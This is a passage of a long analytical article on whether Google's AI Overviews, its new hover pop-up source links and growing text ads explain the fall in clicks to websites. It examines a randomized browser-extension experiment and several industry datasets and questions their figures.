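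Under this argument, some people still want more than the summary, and the pop-up may well help them. But they would be a minority, and many of them would have found a link anyway, so very few people would click only because of the pop-up. Whether that is right depends on how many visits AI Overviews prevent, and on whether the people who stay on Google are satisfied or just haven't noticed the links.

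### Lost clicks and moved clicks

Suppose a cleaning site is the top organic result for "how to get red wine out of a carpet." If a user reads the AI Overview and goes to look for baking soda, the click is lost, because no website gets a visit. A click on a source in the AI Overview instead of the organic result has only moved, whether it goes to the same cleaning site or to a rival.

Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, wrote in July 2026 that AI features in Search were sending websites "billions of clicks" every week, Search Engine Roundtable reported. Some of those clicks would have gone to ordinary results if there had been no AI answer, and Fox gave no figures for estimating how many.

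In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) warns that publishers who keep their pages out of AI answers would lose fewer clicks than they now get from AI features, since some readers would arrive through ordinary results. In *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, Southern (2026) reports that one site opted out to estimate how many clicks the AI features had been sending it. The site also saw a possible rise in clicks on its regular listings.

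To tell whether an AI answer stops people from clicking or shifts their clicks to other websites, a researcher has to record their clicks to every website and find out what they would have done without the answer.

### An experiment with hidden AI Overviews

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* came close to doing this. Agarwal and Sen, of the Indian School of Business and Carnegie Mellon University, published the results in April 2026 and a revision with slightly different totals in June.

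Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and they installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks. The extension also checked their previous 20 days of browsing so the researchers could exclude people who rarely used Google or mainly used their computers to fill in surveys. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening, 1,065 remained, according to PPC Land. The researchers also removed 19 people who worked for Google rating search results.

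The software then assigned each person to a group at random. Google looked the same as usual for 396 people. For another 374, the extension deleted any AI Overview and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for every search. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

Google still produced the AI Overviews that the extension hid, so Agarwal and Sen knew which searches would have shown one. They could therefore compare the same kind of search in both groups. Over two weeks the two groups made 68,089 searches, and about 41% of these triggered an AI Overview. The revised results for those searches were:

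| | AI Overview shown | AI Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on websites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches without a click on a website | 73% | 54% |

Some people click several results on one page, so 0.62 clicks per search does not mean that 62% of searches led to a click. The figures leave out clicks on ads, so a search that led only to an ad click counts as one without a click.

Showing the AI Overview cut clicks by about 40%. Hiding it raised them by 68%, a larger percentage because it is measured from a smaller number. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More AI Search Links, Still No Click Data For SEOs* reports that clicks rose 38% when the researchers removed AI Overviews, but 38% was the April figure for the drop in clicks when AI Overviews were shown.

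These clicks disappeared rather than moving to other websites. Agarwal and Sen counted clicks to any outside website from anywhere on the page, including the citation links, so the total would still include a click that had moved to a rival. The missing clicks did not go to advertisers either. In the April version, people in both groups clicked ads 0.02 times per search, and clicks on Google's own pages hardly differed between the groups. The researchers caution that they measured these two kinds of clicks less precisely.

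### What random assignment adds

Most earlier estimates compared clicks before and after AI Overviews arrived, or compared searches that had an AI Overview with searches that didn't. A before-and-after comparison attributes the whole change in clicks to AI Overviews. If Google also added more ads or answer boxes during that time, those would have reduced clicks too. Comparing searches with and without AI Overviews has the same weakness as Pew's figures, because searches that trigger AI Overviews differ from those that don't.

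Participants were randomly assigned to see AI Overviews or have them hidden. The two groups were similar in age, previous browsing and comfort with AI tools, and whatever else happened on the web that January happened to both. Any difference in clicks must therefore come from hiding the AI Overviews or from chance, and the gap of 0.25 clicks per search is far larger than chance is likely to produce.

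Agarwal and Sen also checked the searches that triggered no AI Overview, where the extension had no overview to hide. As expected, the groups clicked about equally often on these searches, at 0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search in the April version. After the two weeks, they swapped the groups, when about 60% of participants were still using the extension. Clicks fell for the people who now saw AI Overviews and rose for those who no longer did.

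Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, could not assign people at random, so they used the gradual rollout of AI Overviews to compare English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in other languages. They found that AI Overviews reduced visits from search engines to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes this measure, according to Southern (2026) in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*. The method works only if, without AI Overviews, visits to the English articles and the other versions would have risen and fallen together.

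The 40% is much larger than the 5% partly because it applies only to searches with an AI Overview. Across all searches in Agarwal and Sen's April data, people who saw Google as usual clicked about 19% less than people with the AI Overviews hidden. The rest of the gap could have several causes. For instance, Wikipedia is one of the sites that AI Overviews cite most, so it may regain some visits that other sites don't.

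The experiment covers only paid volunteers in one country, all on desktop computers, so it can't test whether the losses are worse on phones, as Radsch (2026) suspects in *No Cure Without Evidence?*. Hiding AI Overviews from a few hundred people for two weeks also can't show what would happen if Google abandoned the feature, since some users might take their questions to a chatbot.

### Why people stayed on Google

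Of every 100 searches that triggered an AI Overview, 54 would not have led to a website visit even with the AI Overview hidden, and 27 led to a visit with it shown. In the other 19, the AI Overview prevented a visit. This assumes that an AI Overview never prompts an extra visit, which is probably not quite true. If the doubters are right, the people who made those 19 searches had what they needed.

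A survey at the end of the experiment supports this. Both groups were equally satisfied with Google Search and gave it the same ratings for the quality of information and how easy it was to find. Radsch, who directs a centre on media and digital governance at the Open Markets Institute, took this as evidence that AI Overviews give users nothing. It also means that the people who saw AI Overviews did not feel worse off, though they visited far fewer websites. If many of them had wanted to visit a source and failed to find the link, they would probably have given lower ratings.

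The survey was a coarse measure because people answered it only once, after two weeks. Agarwal told Seufert, in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that it might have missed small gains in convenience. It might also have missed small frustrations with links. It did pick up strong feelings, as people in the AI Mode group rated their satisfaction more than a point lower on the five-point scale.

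AI Overviews reduced clicks only when they were at the top of the page, as more than 87% of them were. When they appeared further down, people clicked about 0.7 times per search whether or not the extension hid them. Some people may have found what they wanted before they reached the AI Overview. Google may also put it lower for searches in which people want a particular website. Agarwal and Sen did not vary the position at random, so they can't tell whether either explanation is right.

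In the interview with Seufert, Agarwal guessed that people use the AI Overview because it is the first thing they see, and are just as happy with ordinary results when it isn't there. If so, people take the first thing that answers their question and don't necessarily prefer summaries to websites. The pop-up may still get few clicks, because it opens inside the answer, where the user may already have read enough.

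The experiment also gives an idea of how many more clicks citation links would need to make up for the loss. They supplied 7% or 8% of the clicks on pages with an AI Overview. In 1,000 such searches, that is about 28 of the 370 clicks, while the AI Overview reduces clicks to websites by 250. Doubling the clicks on citation links would recover about a ninth of the loss, and less if some of the new clicks had moved from organic results. Recovering all of it would take a tenfold increase. Pew's data implied a sevenfold increase, or about eighteenfold if only desktop links improved. Agarwal and Sen's figure is already for desktop alone, because all their participants used desktop computers.

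The last participants finished the original two weeks on 10 February 2026, a week before Google released the pop-ups, so the 7% or 8% applies to the old links. Agarwal told Seufert that nobody yet knew the effect of Google's more prominent links. Agarwal and Sen's experiment is the best evidence for the doubters' argument, but in an article on their findings they suggest making source links "substantially more prominent" as one way to preserve traffic.

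The pop-ups also appear in AI Mode, where people clicked even less. Participants sent there made 0.36 clicks per search, against 0.53 for those using Google as usual. The researchers counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, so the 0.36 figure should, if anything, be too high. But many people left this group or installed tools to get ordinary results back, so those who stayed may not be typical.

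### How Ahrefs arrived at 58%

The SEO software company Ahrefs published a larger estimate about two weeks before the pop-ups arrived. In *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%*, Law (2026) compared 150,000 search terms that triggered an AI Overview in December 2025 with 150,000 informational terms that did not. He used Search Console data to calculate the desktop click-through rate of the top organic result for both sets in December 2025 and in December 2023, before AI Overviews existed.

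| CTR of the top organic result | December 2023 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search terms without an AI Overview | 7.57% | 3.89% | −49% |
| Search terms with an AI Overview in 2025 | 7.26% | 1.57% | −78% |

The click-through rate for search terms with an AI Overview fell 78%, from 7.26% to 1.57%. But the rate for terms without one also fell by almost half, from 7.57%, so something else must have been reducing clicks as well. Law assumed that this would have affected both sets equally. On that assumption, the 7.26% would have fallen to 3.73% without AI Overviews. The actual rate was 58% lower than that.

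Law's figures imply that a top page that got 100 clicks in 2023 would now get about 22 from the same number of impressions. The general decline accounts for about 49 of the 78 lost clicks and AI Overviews for about 30, with rounding. Law also writes that Google now "keeps" 58 of every 100 clicks a top page could once earn, but the 58% is a share of the clicks the page could have expected in December 2025, after the general decline.

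The comparison group makes Law's estimate much better than the raw fall, but searches weren't randomly assigned to get AI Overviews. Google decides which ones do, and it may choose questions that are easy to answer on the results page. Clicks on those searches might have fallen faster even without AI Overviews. In the text, Law writes that AI Overviews "correlate" with lower click-through rates, which is more careful than his headline.

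Still, the experiment found a similar drop. The first organic result got 48% fewer clicks per search when an AI Overview was at the top of the page (0.12) than when the extension hid it (0.23). Both this drop and Law's 58% are larger than the 40% drop for all websites, partly because the top result loses the largest share of its clicks. In Law's data, the loss shrinks to 19% for the tenth result. His method also tracks one position on the page at a time, so it can't distinguish a lost click from one that moved to a source in the answer.

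### Google's "bounce clicks"

Google accepts that some clicks disappear but says they were worth little. Liz Reid said in December 2024 that the visitors Google sent to publishers were of higher quality and spent more time on their sites (Fortune, 2024). Reid (2025) wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total organic clicks were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning clicks after which the user doesn't quickly click back.

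Reid repeated her argument about "bounce clicks" on a Bloomberg podcast in April 2026, which Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop* quotes at length. She argued that AI Overviews spare people a page visit if they only want a fact or would have opened the wrong page, while someone who wanted to read an article for five minutes will still read it. Search Engine Journal's *Google Pushes “Bounce Clicks” Explanation For AI Overview Traffic Loss* notes that she again gave no data.

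Reid and the doubters both think the summary is enough for people with a quick question. Reid adds that publishers lose nothing of value in those cases.

Agarwal and Sen tested the claim that AI Overviews mainly prevent bounces in their June revision. If that were true, hiding the Overviews should bring the bounces back and make visits in that group look worse, but the visits looked no worse. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*, reports that about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page in both groups. About 18% of visits in both groups ended within ten seconds without any interaction, and time on the website did not differ measurably.

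By a rough calculation, this is far from what Reid described. In 1,000 searches with AI Overviews, about 67 of the 370 visits (18%) would be very short. Hiding the AI Overviews adds 250 visits. If all of these were very short, the share of very short visits would rise to 51%, and if only half were, it would still rise to 31%. The researchers could have missed a small difference, but they are unlikely to have missed one that large.

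Google could still be right about something Agarwal and Sen did not measure. Sen told Seufert that they couldn't see whether people bought anything, and that they had too few clicks from inside AI Overviews to study separately. Visitors who come through a citation link may be unusually interested. But Reid herself defined quality in 2025 by whether people quickly click back, and Agarwal and Sen found no difference on that measure.

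Reid's claim about stable totals is harder to test. It depends on AI Overviews making people search more. Alphabet, Google's parent company, put the increase at more than 10% for the types of search that show AI Overviews, according to PPC Land. In the April version of the experiment, people who saw AI Overviews made 98 searches on average in two weeks, and people who didn't made five fewer. The difference had a margin of error of about 17 searches either way, so an increase as large as Alphabet's is possible. But people would have to make 68% more of these searches to cancel out a 40% fall in clicks per search. A stable total from one year to the next also doesn't show how many clicks websites would have got without AI Overviews.

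### Four kinds of question

The strength of the doubters' argument depends on what the person searching wanted. Southern reports that AI Overviews appeared for 53% of informational searches in the experiment, 15% of searches for a particular website and 6% of searches by people who wanted to buy or do something. Clicks fell measurably only for the informational searches. Even these vary, from questions with a one-word answer to ones that take hours of reading.

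The doubters' argument is strongest for unit conversions. Someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce needs one number and gains nothing from a card listing three conversion websites. Google was answering such questions on its own page long before AI Overviews, a point Reid also made about people who ask when the next full moon is. Websites therefore can't have lost many of these visits to AI Overviews, and the pop-ups can restore few of them.

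People comparing products still have to buy one after they read the answer. "The answer doesn't buy the pair of shoes", as Reid told Bloomberg. That is more reassuring for shops than for reviewers. Someone choosing between two dishwashers might read a summary of three reviews and go straight to a retailer, so the sites that tested the machines get nothing. Those readers might click a card if they want a detail that the summary omits, such as how loud each machine is, and Marchant expected the pop-ups to help in such cases. AI Overviews appeared on about 95% of comparison searches in data from the agency Seer Interactive, according to Search Engine Land. The experiment provides little evidence about people who are ready to buy, because it recorded only about 500 such searches with an AI Overview, going by the published percentages.

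An answer about breaking news can be out of date within minutes. A person following a wildfire near their home wants the latest report, a map and perhaps a live video, and will want them again in an hour. Google says it shows AI Overviews only when it is confident in them and they add something, but Xu and colleagues note that Google doesn't publish its criteria. Other news searches, such as one for last night's football score, need only a short answer, like the unit conversion. The share of all news searches that ended without a click rose from 56% to nearly 69% in the year after AI Overviews launched, according to figures from the data firm Similarweb reported in the Columbia Journalism Review. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed, and the figures don't distinguish between these two kinds of search.

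The argument is weakest for a medical question whose answer the reader wants to verify. Someone who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with their blood pressure tablets gets an answer immediately, but may not dare to act on it without a reason to believe it. A card naming a hospital offers one. The name alone may be enough, even if the AI has misread the hospital's page. A more careful reader will open the page to see what the hospital wrote. Agarwal and Sen did not report medical searches separately, so their experiment can't show how many people check the source of a medical answer.

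## What the text-ad figures show

Websites can lose clicks to advertisers as well as to AI answers. The SEO consultant Aleyda Solis (2026) suspected that her profession was blaming AI Overviews for too much of the decline in organic clicks. In *Search Isn’t Just Turning to AI, it’s being Re-Monetized*, she looked at where else on Google's results pages those clicks were going. She published it on 14 February 2026, three days before Google announced the hover pop-ups.

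She used estimates from Similarweb, which tracks the browsing of a panel of people, for 15,956 popular US search queries. The queries covered headphones, jeans and online games (5,000 each) and greeting cards (956). She compared January 2025 with January 2026 for each category. In the table, text ads are paid listings that look much like ordinary results, and product listing ads show a picture and a price. The first four rows are shares of all clicks.

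| January 2025 → January 2026 | Headphones | Jeans | Greeting cards | Online games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic results | 73% → 50% | 73% → 56% | 88% → 75% | 95% → 84% |
| Text ads | 3% → 16% | 7% → 16% | 9% → 16% | 3% → 13% |
| Product listing ads | 13% → 20% | 11% → 18% | 1% → 3% | 0% → 0% |
| Other unpaid features | 11% → 14% | 9% → 10% | 2% → 6% | 2% → 3% |
| Zero-click searches | 63% → 63% | 65% → 61% | 51% → 53% | 43% → 50% |
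| Results pages with an AI Overview | 2.3% → 32.8% | 2.3% → 12.1% | 0.9% → 22.0% | 0.4% → 29.8% |

Text ads gained 7 to 13 percentage points of click share, and organic results lost 11 to 23. Solis also writes that text ads "roughly tripled or quadrupled" their share in every category, but this is true only of online games. Their share rose more than fivefold for headphones, slightly more than doubled for jeans and nearly doubled for greeting cards.

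The click shares in each column add up to 100%, so no share is left for the citation links in AI Overviews. Similarweb either counts clicks on those links under another heading or doesn't count them at all.

### From shares to clicks

A site owner needs to know how many people visit, and the total number of clicks changed a lot during the year. Multiplying Solis's totals by her shares gives approximate numbers of clicks:

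| January 2025 → January 2026 | Headphones | Jeans | Greeting cards | Online games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clicks | 2.5m → 1.8m | 5.5m → 4.3m | 178,000 → 200,000 | 2.0m → 2.2m |
| Organic clicks | 1.83m → 0.90m | 4.02m → 2.41m | 157,000 → 150,000 | 1.90m → 1.85m |
| Change in organic clicks | −51% | −40% | −4% | −3% |
| Text-ad clicks | 75,000 → 288,000 | 385,000 → 688,000 | 16,000 → 32,000 | 60,000 → 286,000 |
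| Product-ad clicks | 325,000 → 360,000 | 605,000 → 774,000 | 2,000 → 6,000 | 0 → 0 |

The headline finding was that organic results lost click share in all four categories. The number of organic clicks fell heavily in two categories and hardly at all in the others. Organic clicks on headphone searches halved, a bigger loss than the 23-point fall in share might suggest. For greeting cards, organic share fell 13 points, but organic clicks fell only about 4% because total clicks grew. The 3% fall in organic clicks for online games is small enough that it could be due to rounding in Solis's figures.

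Product ads' share of headphone clicks rose from 13% to 20%, mostly because there were fewer clicks in total. The ads got only about 11% more clicks, and their share would have risen to 18% even if they had gained none.

Ads can explain less than a third of the decline in organic clicks for headphones and jeans. Organic results lost about 925,000 headphone clicks, while text ads and product ads together gained about 248,000. Even if every new ad click came from someone who would otherwise have chosen an organic result, ads would account for only 27% of the loss for headphones and 29% for jeans, and the remaining clicks didn't go to anything else on the page.

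Ads did better in the two growing categories. They took nearly all the extra clicks on greeting-card searches, and text ads for online games gained more clicks than the category as a whole. Site owners in these categories lost few visits but got none of the growth.

### Ads or AI Overviews

Solis concluded that text ads were the "single biggest measurable driver" of the organic decline. She could count clicks on ads, but she acknowledges that her data show only how often AI Overviews appeared, not how many clicks they captured or prevented. AI Overviews might therefore have caused more of the decline than text ads did.

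Her best evidence against blaming AI is that zero-click rates were mostly stable. If AI Overviews were keeping many more people on Google, more searches should have ended without a click. In the revised results of Agarwal and Sen's experiment, an AI Overview raised the zero-click rate by 19 points on the searches where it appeared. AI Overviews spread to about another 30% of headphone results pages, so by this rough estimate the zero-click rate for headphones should have risen by about six points, but it stayed at 63%. For jeans, it should have risen by two points but fell by four.

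For online games, the same calculation predicts a rise of about six points, and the rate rose by seven. For greeting cards, it predicts a rise of four points, and the rate rose by two. The comparison is rough because the experiment covered all kinds of searches and counted a search that led only to an ad as zero-click. But it suggests that AI Overviews had less effect on people shopping for headphones and jeans than on people looking for a game. That would fit the experiment, in which clicks fell measurably only on informational searches.

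A steady zero-click rate doesn't entirely rule out an effect from AI Overviews, though, because people may still click but open fewer results. Solis gives search totals for greeting cards and online games. In January 2025 people made 200,000 greeting-card searches and 178,000 clicks, or 89 clicks per 100 searches. A year later there were 59 per 100. For games the number fell from 111 to 67. People who clicked seem to have opened fewer results each. If someone used to try three games sites per search and now tries one, two sites lose a visit but the zero-click rate stays the same. An AI Overview that recommends one good site could have this effect. It's also possible that Similarweb changed how it counts searches or clicks.

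Solis gives no search totals for headphones and jeans, the two categories with the large losses, so readers can't tell whether people clicked less or searched less. She also doesn't say whether she used the same 5,000 queries in both months. If she used the most popular queries from January 2025 for both, the headphone queries would probably have lost searches by the next January, because many people search for a particular model and newer models had come out.

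AI Overviews can also raise ads' share of clicks just by reducing organic clicks. Suppose organic results get 90 of every 100 clicks and ads get 10. If AI Overviews remove 40% of the organic clicks and don't change the ad clicks, organic results get 54 and the ads' share rises from 10% to about 16%. Text ads in Solis's categories did get more clicks, so this can be only part of the explanation for them.

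Barry Schwartz titled his report on the analysis *Data: Google AI Overview Clicks Shifting To Shopping Search Ads* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026). Solis's figures can't show such a shift because they don't include data on whether users went from an AI Overview to an ad. Agarwal and Sen looked for this shift in their experiment and found no sign of it.

### How far the four categories reach

Solis chose categories in which companies have something to sell, and ads got between 13% and 36% of clicks in them. She included no news queries, which usually give companies less to advertise. Search Engine Journal reports Similarweb figures showing that paid ads got only about 6% of clicks across all US searches from January to April 2026. Even if ads had received no clicks a year earlier, they could have taken at most about six points of click share overall from the rest of Google's results.

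The people in Agarwal and Sen's experiment also clicked few ads. Even on searches without an AI Overview, those using Google as usual averaged 0.05 ad clicks per search.

The 6% figure comes from *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026), a report by the audience research company SparkToro. The report also found that paid clicks had grown a great deal since 2024. But SparkToro used a different firm's panel in 2024, and unusually many people on it had ad blockers, so some of the growth probably comes from the change of panel.

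Two publishers that review products lost many of their clicks from the headphone queries. In January 2025 the technology site CNET got 118,000 organic clicks from these queries and the New York Times got 79,000. By January 2026 neither was among the ten sites with the most organic clicks. The site in ninth place had 31,000, so CNET must have lost about three quarters of its clicks or more. YouTube's clicks rose from 178,000 to 244,000. Reddit, which had been first, lost 60%, so professional publishers were not the only sites to lose clicks.

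### Buying back lost visitors

Solis describes a cycle in which sites lose organic clicks and buy ads to replace them, which makes it even harder for organic results to get clicks. Bose fits this well, as its organic clicks from headphone searches fell from 98,000 to 47,000 while its paid clicks rose from 56,000 to 84,000. Bose was probably paying for some visits it could have had for free, from people who were looking for Bose anyway and clicked its ad instead of its organic listing.

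Other companies don't fit this cycle. The greeting-card site Blue Mountain lost 41% of its organic clicks and dropped out of the ten biggest ad buyers, where it had been first. Best Buy lost both organic and paid clicks on headphone searches. The cycle may be real for some companies, but two months of data can't show which change came first, and Solis counted ad clicks, not ad spending.

The increase may also be smaller than it appears, because Solis's figures for individual advertisers don't match the overall share. Text ads got 3% of games clicks in January 2025, or about 60,000. But the ten biggest advertisers in that category had about 106,000 paid clicks between them. One of them, the games site Poki, had 56,000, which Solis gives as 47% of paid traffic. That implies a total of about 119,000. On that count, ads already had 6% of clicks, and ad clicks roughly doubled instead of nearly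 quintupling.

The greeting card figures have a similar problem. Six advertisers that Solis names got about 22,000 paid clicks in January 2025, but her click shares imply only about 18,000 for all ads. Similarweb may compile its site lists differently from its click shares, but Solis doesn't explain the gap. If the site lists are right, ads started from a higher level and grew less than in the headline figures.

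### More ads or higher bids

Text ads could gain clicks because Google shows more of them or because companies spend more bidding for ad positions. Search Engine Land's *Paid search click share doubles as organic clicks fall* attributes the gain to Google's "aggressive expansion" of ad space. Solis did not count ad positions, so her figures don't show whether Google added any. Search Engine Journal's *Google Text Ad Click Share Rises Sharply In Some Verticals* says the cause is unknown.

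Advertisers' records provide limited evidence. The marketing agency Tinuiti's *Digital Ads Benchmark Report Q4 2025* covers campaigns the agency manages, with over $4 billion in annual spending, and compares the same clients over time. Clicks on these clients' Google text ads rose 9% in the last quarter of 2025 from a year earlier, the fastest growth in 19 quarters. The average price of a click rose only 2%.

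Search Engine Journal presented Tinuiti's figure as independent support for Solis, and both sources do show text ads gaining clicks. But Tinuiti's 9% increase is far smaller than any of hers, the lowest of which is about 80%, for jeans. This may be partly because Tinuiti's clients are in many industries and its comparison of existing clients misses the clicks that new advertisers win. Even so, the gap is a reason not to apply Solis's growth rates outside her four categories.

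If companies had mainly been bidding harder for the same positions, the price of a click should have risen faster than it did. Tinuiti also found that people had become less likely to click a text ad since early 2024, but total clicks still grew because ads appeared much more often. That increase could come from more ads per page, more searches, or ads on searches that used to have none.

A change at Amazon may also explain a good part of the rise for headphones. In July 2025 Amazon stopped running nearly all its product ads on Google in the US, though it kept its text ads. Tinuiti thinks the cut in product ads helped other retailers get clicks, possibly on text ads too. In Solis's data, Amazon bought the most headphone clicks in January 2026, with 90,000. If Tinuiti is right, almost all of those must have come from text ads, which would be nearly a third of all text-ad clicks in the category.

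Google was also changing how its ads looked. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Results Page With Large Sponsored Results Ad Grouping* (2025) shows a test from that May in which Google grouped several ads under one large "Sponsored results" heading. Google later adopted the heading, added a button that hides the ads, and said the ads were no bigger than before. A new layout can change how many people click even if the number and size of the ads stay the same.

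Alphabet's *Management’s Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for 2025, gives worldwide figures. Paid clicks rose 6% that year and the average price of a click rose 7%, so higher prices added about as much to revenue growth as extra clicks did. Alphabet credits more searches, higher spending by advertisers and improvements to its ads, but doesn't say how much each contributed. The figures also include ads in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play.

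Search Engine Land reports Seer Interactive's data on 53 brands from January 2025 to February 2026. Over that period, the click-through rate of ads rose from 14.6% to 16.2% on pages with an AI Overview and fell from 26% to 21.8% on pages without one, where it was still higher. The rise might mean that AI Overviews had become less of an obstacle to ads, or that Google had begun showing AI Overviews on searches by people who were more ready to buy.

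Optmyzr's *The State of Google Ads Q2 2026 Benchmark Report* (2026) says AI Overviews are reducing the space for ads and making each click more expensive. That is hard to reconcile with the results for Tinuiti's clients, whose ads were appearing more often at nearly the same price. Optmyzr sells ad-management software and Tinuiti manages ads for a fee, so each sees mainly its own customers' accounts.

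Text ads kept gaining clicks during 2026. According to Karooya, an advertising software company that summarises Tinuiti's reports, clicks on text ads rose 11% from a year earlier in the first quarter and 8% in the second, while the price of a click rose 1% and then 3%. Tinuiti's *Digital Ads Benchmark Report Q3 2026* (2026) describes growth in spending on Google search ads as roughly steady. These reports don't cover organic clicks, so they can't show whether ads were still gaining a share of all clicks.

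Search Engine Journal similarly argued in August 2026 that paid clicks had grown while organic clicks declined, but that this didn't establish that people had moved from organic results to ads, because many of those who saw an AI Overview in Pew's study stopped browsing.

### Why people read the two stories together

Solis's data end in January 2026, before the pop-ups arrived, so they can't show whether the pop-ups worked. Repeating her analysis with newer data might not show this either, because it doesn't measure clicks on citation links separately.

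The timing still made the two stories look like one. Search Engine Journal covered Solis's analysis on the day Stein announced the pop-ups, and put both in the headline of its round-up that Friday. Solis also covered both in her newsletter. In SEOFOMO's *Your Top SEO & AI Search News* (2026), published on 15 February, she urged readers to stop treating the organic decline as just an AI Overview problem. Her figures support that advice much better than the stronger claim that ads matter more than AI. A week later, in SEOFOMO's *This Week's SEO & AI Search News* (2026), she introduced the pop-ups with "Let's see if this time it actually makes a difference".

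Together, the stories suggested that Google was offering websites slightly better links while selling more of the clicks they used to get free. Schwartz made a similar point the day before the pop-ups, writing that Google wanted companies to spend more on ads to get clicks from its new kind of search, or at least that the data seemed to imply this. But an increase in ad clicks isn't evidence of Google's intent, especially since advertisers' own decisions may have caused some of it.

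A better reason to consider the pop-ups and text ads together is that visits lost to ads can hide visits gained from the pop-ups. Suppose a site that reviews headphones gets 1,000 visits a month from organic results and 20 from citation links. The pop-ups double the visits from citation links to 40, but in the same month the site loses 100 organic visits to ads. Its total falls from 1,020 to 940 even though the pop-ups worked. In February, the owner could see only the combined total in Search Console, and might reasonably conclude that the pop-ups had failed.

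Ads were also starting to appear inside AI answers, where the citation links are. Search Engine Land reports that by mid-2026, SE Ranking had found text ads on 29.45% of the commercial queries it tried in AI Mode, less than a year after Google began showing them there. Someone reading an AI Mode answer about headphones may now be able to click a shop's ad as well as the reviews the answer cites.

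## What click data after the rollout shows

Nobody has published a count of clicks on the pop-ups. Two widely reported measures improved at about the time Google introduced the pop-ups, but the timing and size of the improvements make it unlikely that the pop-ups were the cause. Since 1 December 2026, Google has shown site owners how many clicks they get from AI answers, but not which of those clicks came from a pop-up.

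### A recovery that began too early

Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) covers 53 brands, 5.47 million search queries and 2.43 billion organic impressions from January 2025 to February 2026. On queries with an AI Overview, the brands' organic click-through rate fell for most of 2025, to 1.3% in December. The agency's forecasting model predicted a further fall, but the rate rose to 2.4% by February.

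| Organic CTR | Jan 2025 | Sept 2025 | Nov 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jan 2026 | Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with an AI Overview | 3.19% | 2.14% | 1.33% | 1.31% | 2.33% | 2.36% |
| Queries without one | 2.75% | 2.99% | 2.45% | 3.16% | 3.88% | 3.82% |

Google announced the pop-ups on 17 February, so at most twelve days of these data come after the launch. The rate rose 1.05 percentage points between December and February, with 1.02 points of the rise in January and 0.03 in February. If the rate stayed at its January level until the launch, and impressions were spread evenly over the month, it would have averaged about 2.40% in the last twelve days. That is 3% higher than in January, a change too small to distinguish from normal variation, because the rate moved by a quarter of a point or more in most months of 2025.

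The click-through rate also rose in January for queries without an AI Overview, where there are no pop-ups to click. A broader factor, perhaps the season, was probably raising click-through rates. Seer Interactive allows for a "January/February seasonal bounce" and says it cannot claim causation.

The agency's method adds another doubt, because it labeled each query by whether the most recent snapshot of its results page had an AI Overview, then used that label for all fourteen months. Some queries in the top row of the table may have had no AI Overview in some months. If Google showed fewer AI Overviews for these queries in January than in December, the rate would have risen even if people treated AI Overviews the same as before.

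A higher click-through rate also doesn't have to mean more visits. On informational queries where the AI Overview cited the brand, impressions jumped from 15.8 million in September 2025 to 33.1 million in October, while clicks stayed at about 400,000, so the click-through rate halved. Clicks then fell to about 302,000 in November. A drop in impressions in January could have produced a "recovery" in the rate without any increase in clicks. The monthly table for 2026 gives only rates, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

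The 2.4% click-through rate in *Google AI Overviews CTR shows early signs of recovery* (Goodwin, 2026) covers clicks to a brand's site from results pages with an AI Overview, including pages where the AI Overview didn't cite the brand. Many of the clicks must have come from ordinary results. The article describes the figure as the click-through rate "on Google's AI Overviews", which readers could take to mean that 2.4% of people clicked a link in the AI answer.

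The study's best-known finding is that cited brands get 120% more clicks per impression than uncited ones on informational queries (2.07% against 0.94%). But one client, with a click-through rate of only 0.20%, accounts for 47% of the impressions in the uncited group. Without that client, the uncited rate is about 1.61% and the advantage of cited brands shrinks to 29%. Some of the remaining advantage may be due to the brands themselves rather than the citations, since Google is more likely to cite well-known sites.

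### Why zero-click rates run from 22% to 68%

The other improvement was in data from Datos, a Semrush-owned company that tracks the browsing of tens of millions of desktop users. According to PPC Land (2026), the share of US searches that ended without a click fell from 24.5% in December 2025 to 22.4% in March 2026, the lowest in the year that Datos covered. The share that led to an organic click rose from 42.0% to 44.9%. In the European Union and the UK, the zero-click rate fell from 22.5% to 19.6%. SparkToro co-founder Rand Fishkin, who worked on the report with Datos, called this "a rare spot of hope for publishers and creators on the web".

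These dates fit the pop-ups better. March was the first full month after the launch, and the panel covers desktop computers, where the pop-ups work. But the increase is too large for the pop-ups to explain. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which also covered only desktop, about 41% of searches brought up an AI Overview, and citation links got about 28 clicks per 1,000 of those searches, or about 11 per 1,000 searches overall. If the pop-ups had doubled that number, the organic share would have risen by about 1.1 points. For the pop-ups to account for the whole 2.9 points, clicks on citation links would have had to reach three and a half times their old level within six weeks.

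The improvement also didn't last. In June, only 40% of US searches led to a click to the open web, a record low according to the next Datos report, which Search Engine Journal covered in August. If both reports measure organic clicks the same way, the US share fell by almost five points in three months with the pop-ups still in place. Another 17.1% of US searches led to sites that Google owns.

SparkToro's own study, which used Similarweb's panel, produced a very different zero-click rate for almost the same months.

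| | Datos | SparkToro and Similarweb |
|---|---|---|
| US zero-click rate | 22.4% (March 2026) | 68.0% (January to April 2026) |
| Reported change | Down from 24.5% in December 2025 | Up from 60.5% in 2024 |
| Devices | Desktop only | Two thirds mobile, one third desktop |
| Search followed by another Google search | Counted separately | Counted as zero-click |

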